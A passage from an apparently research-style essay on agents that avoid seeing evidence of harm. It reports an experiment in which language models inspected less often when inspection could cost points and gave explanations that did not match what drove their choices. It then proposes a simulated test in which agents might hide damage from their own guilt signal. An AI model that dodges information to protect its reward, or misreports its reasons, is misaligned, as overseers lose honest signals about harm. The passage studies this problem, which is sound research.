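In a comparison closer to preemption, inspection was again free, but it could bring a duty to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the launch. o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Sonnet 90%, while the other two still always did. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, o3 went back up to 86% and Sonnet to 96%. Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their points, not avoiding the duty that came with knowing. That is still worrying for a guilt signal, which also takes away points when the agent finds something out. But none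 of the models had a guilt signal, and they had no chance to learn over many trips whether ignorance was worthwhile.

Tafveez's experiment also suggests scoring whether an agent looks separately from whether it acts well. Opus inspected most often, yet it stopped the launch in a smaller share of inspected cases than any other model, perhaps because it also inspected cases where little was wrong. The models' own explanations were unreliable, since rewording the offer of evidence often changed a decision without the model mentioning it.

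A better test would be to train agents with a guilt signal in a simulated delivery world. Each agent would have a learned world model and make thousands of trips. Crossing the field would always flatten the same ten rows, and a counter that the agent couldn't see or affect would record the damage. The guilt signal would fire only when the agent's cameras showed flattened wheat. Researchers would vary the penalty for raising the cameras from 0 to 6 between groups of agents.

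With the payoffs used so far, crossing with the cameras raised is worth 10 minus the deduction for raising them, and the road is worth 6. An agent that cares only about the penalty should cross unseen when the deduction is less than 4 and take the road when it is more. An agent that has come to value the wheat should take the road whatever the deduction. Comparing how much the agent damages the wheat and how much it looks as the deduction shrinks would separate four cases.

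| Crop damage as looking away gets cheaper | Looking at the field | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Stays the same | Compliance |
| Rises | Falls | Preemption |
| Stays low | Falls | The agent takes the road but also avoids upsetting sights |
| Stays high | Stays the same | The guilt signal is too weak to matter |

Another group would train without the penalty, to rule out other reasons for raising the cameras, such as glare from the wet field. Each group would need many agents trained from different random starting points.

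The researchers could also test whether the order of learning matters. Half the agents would be able to raise their cameras from the start. The other half would train with fixed cameras until they reliably took the road, then gain control of them. If the second half kept to the road even though there was no penalty for looking away, early training would have taught them to protect the wheat even when they could avoid seeing the damage. Designers would then have a reason to keep an agent's sensors out of its control while it is learning what to protect. If the second half soon began to cross the wheat with their cameras raised, fixing the cameras would only have postponed the problem.
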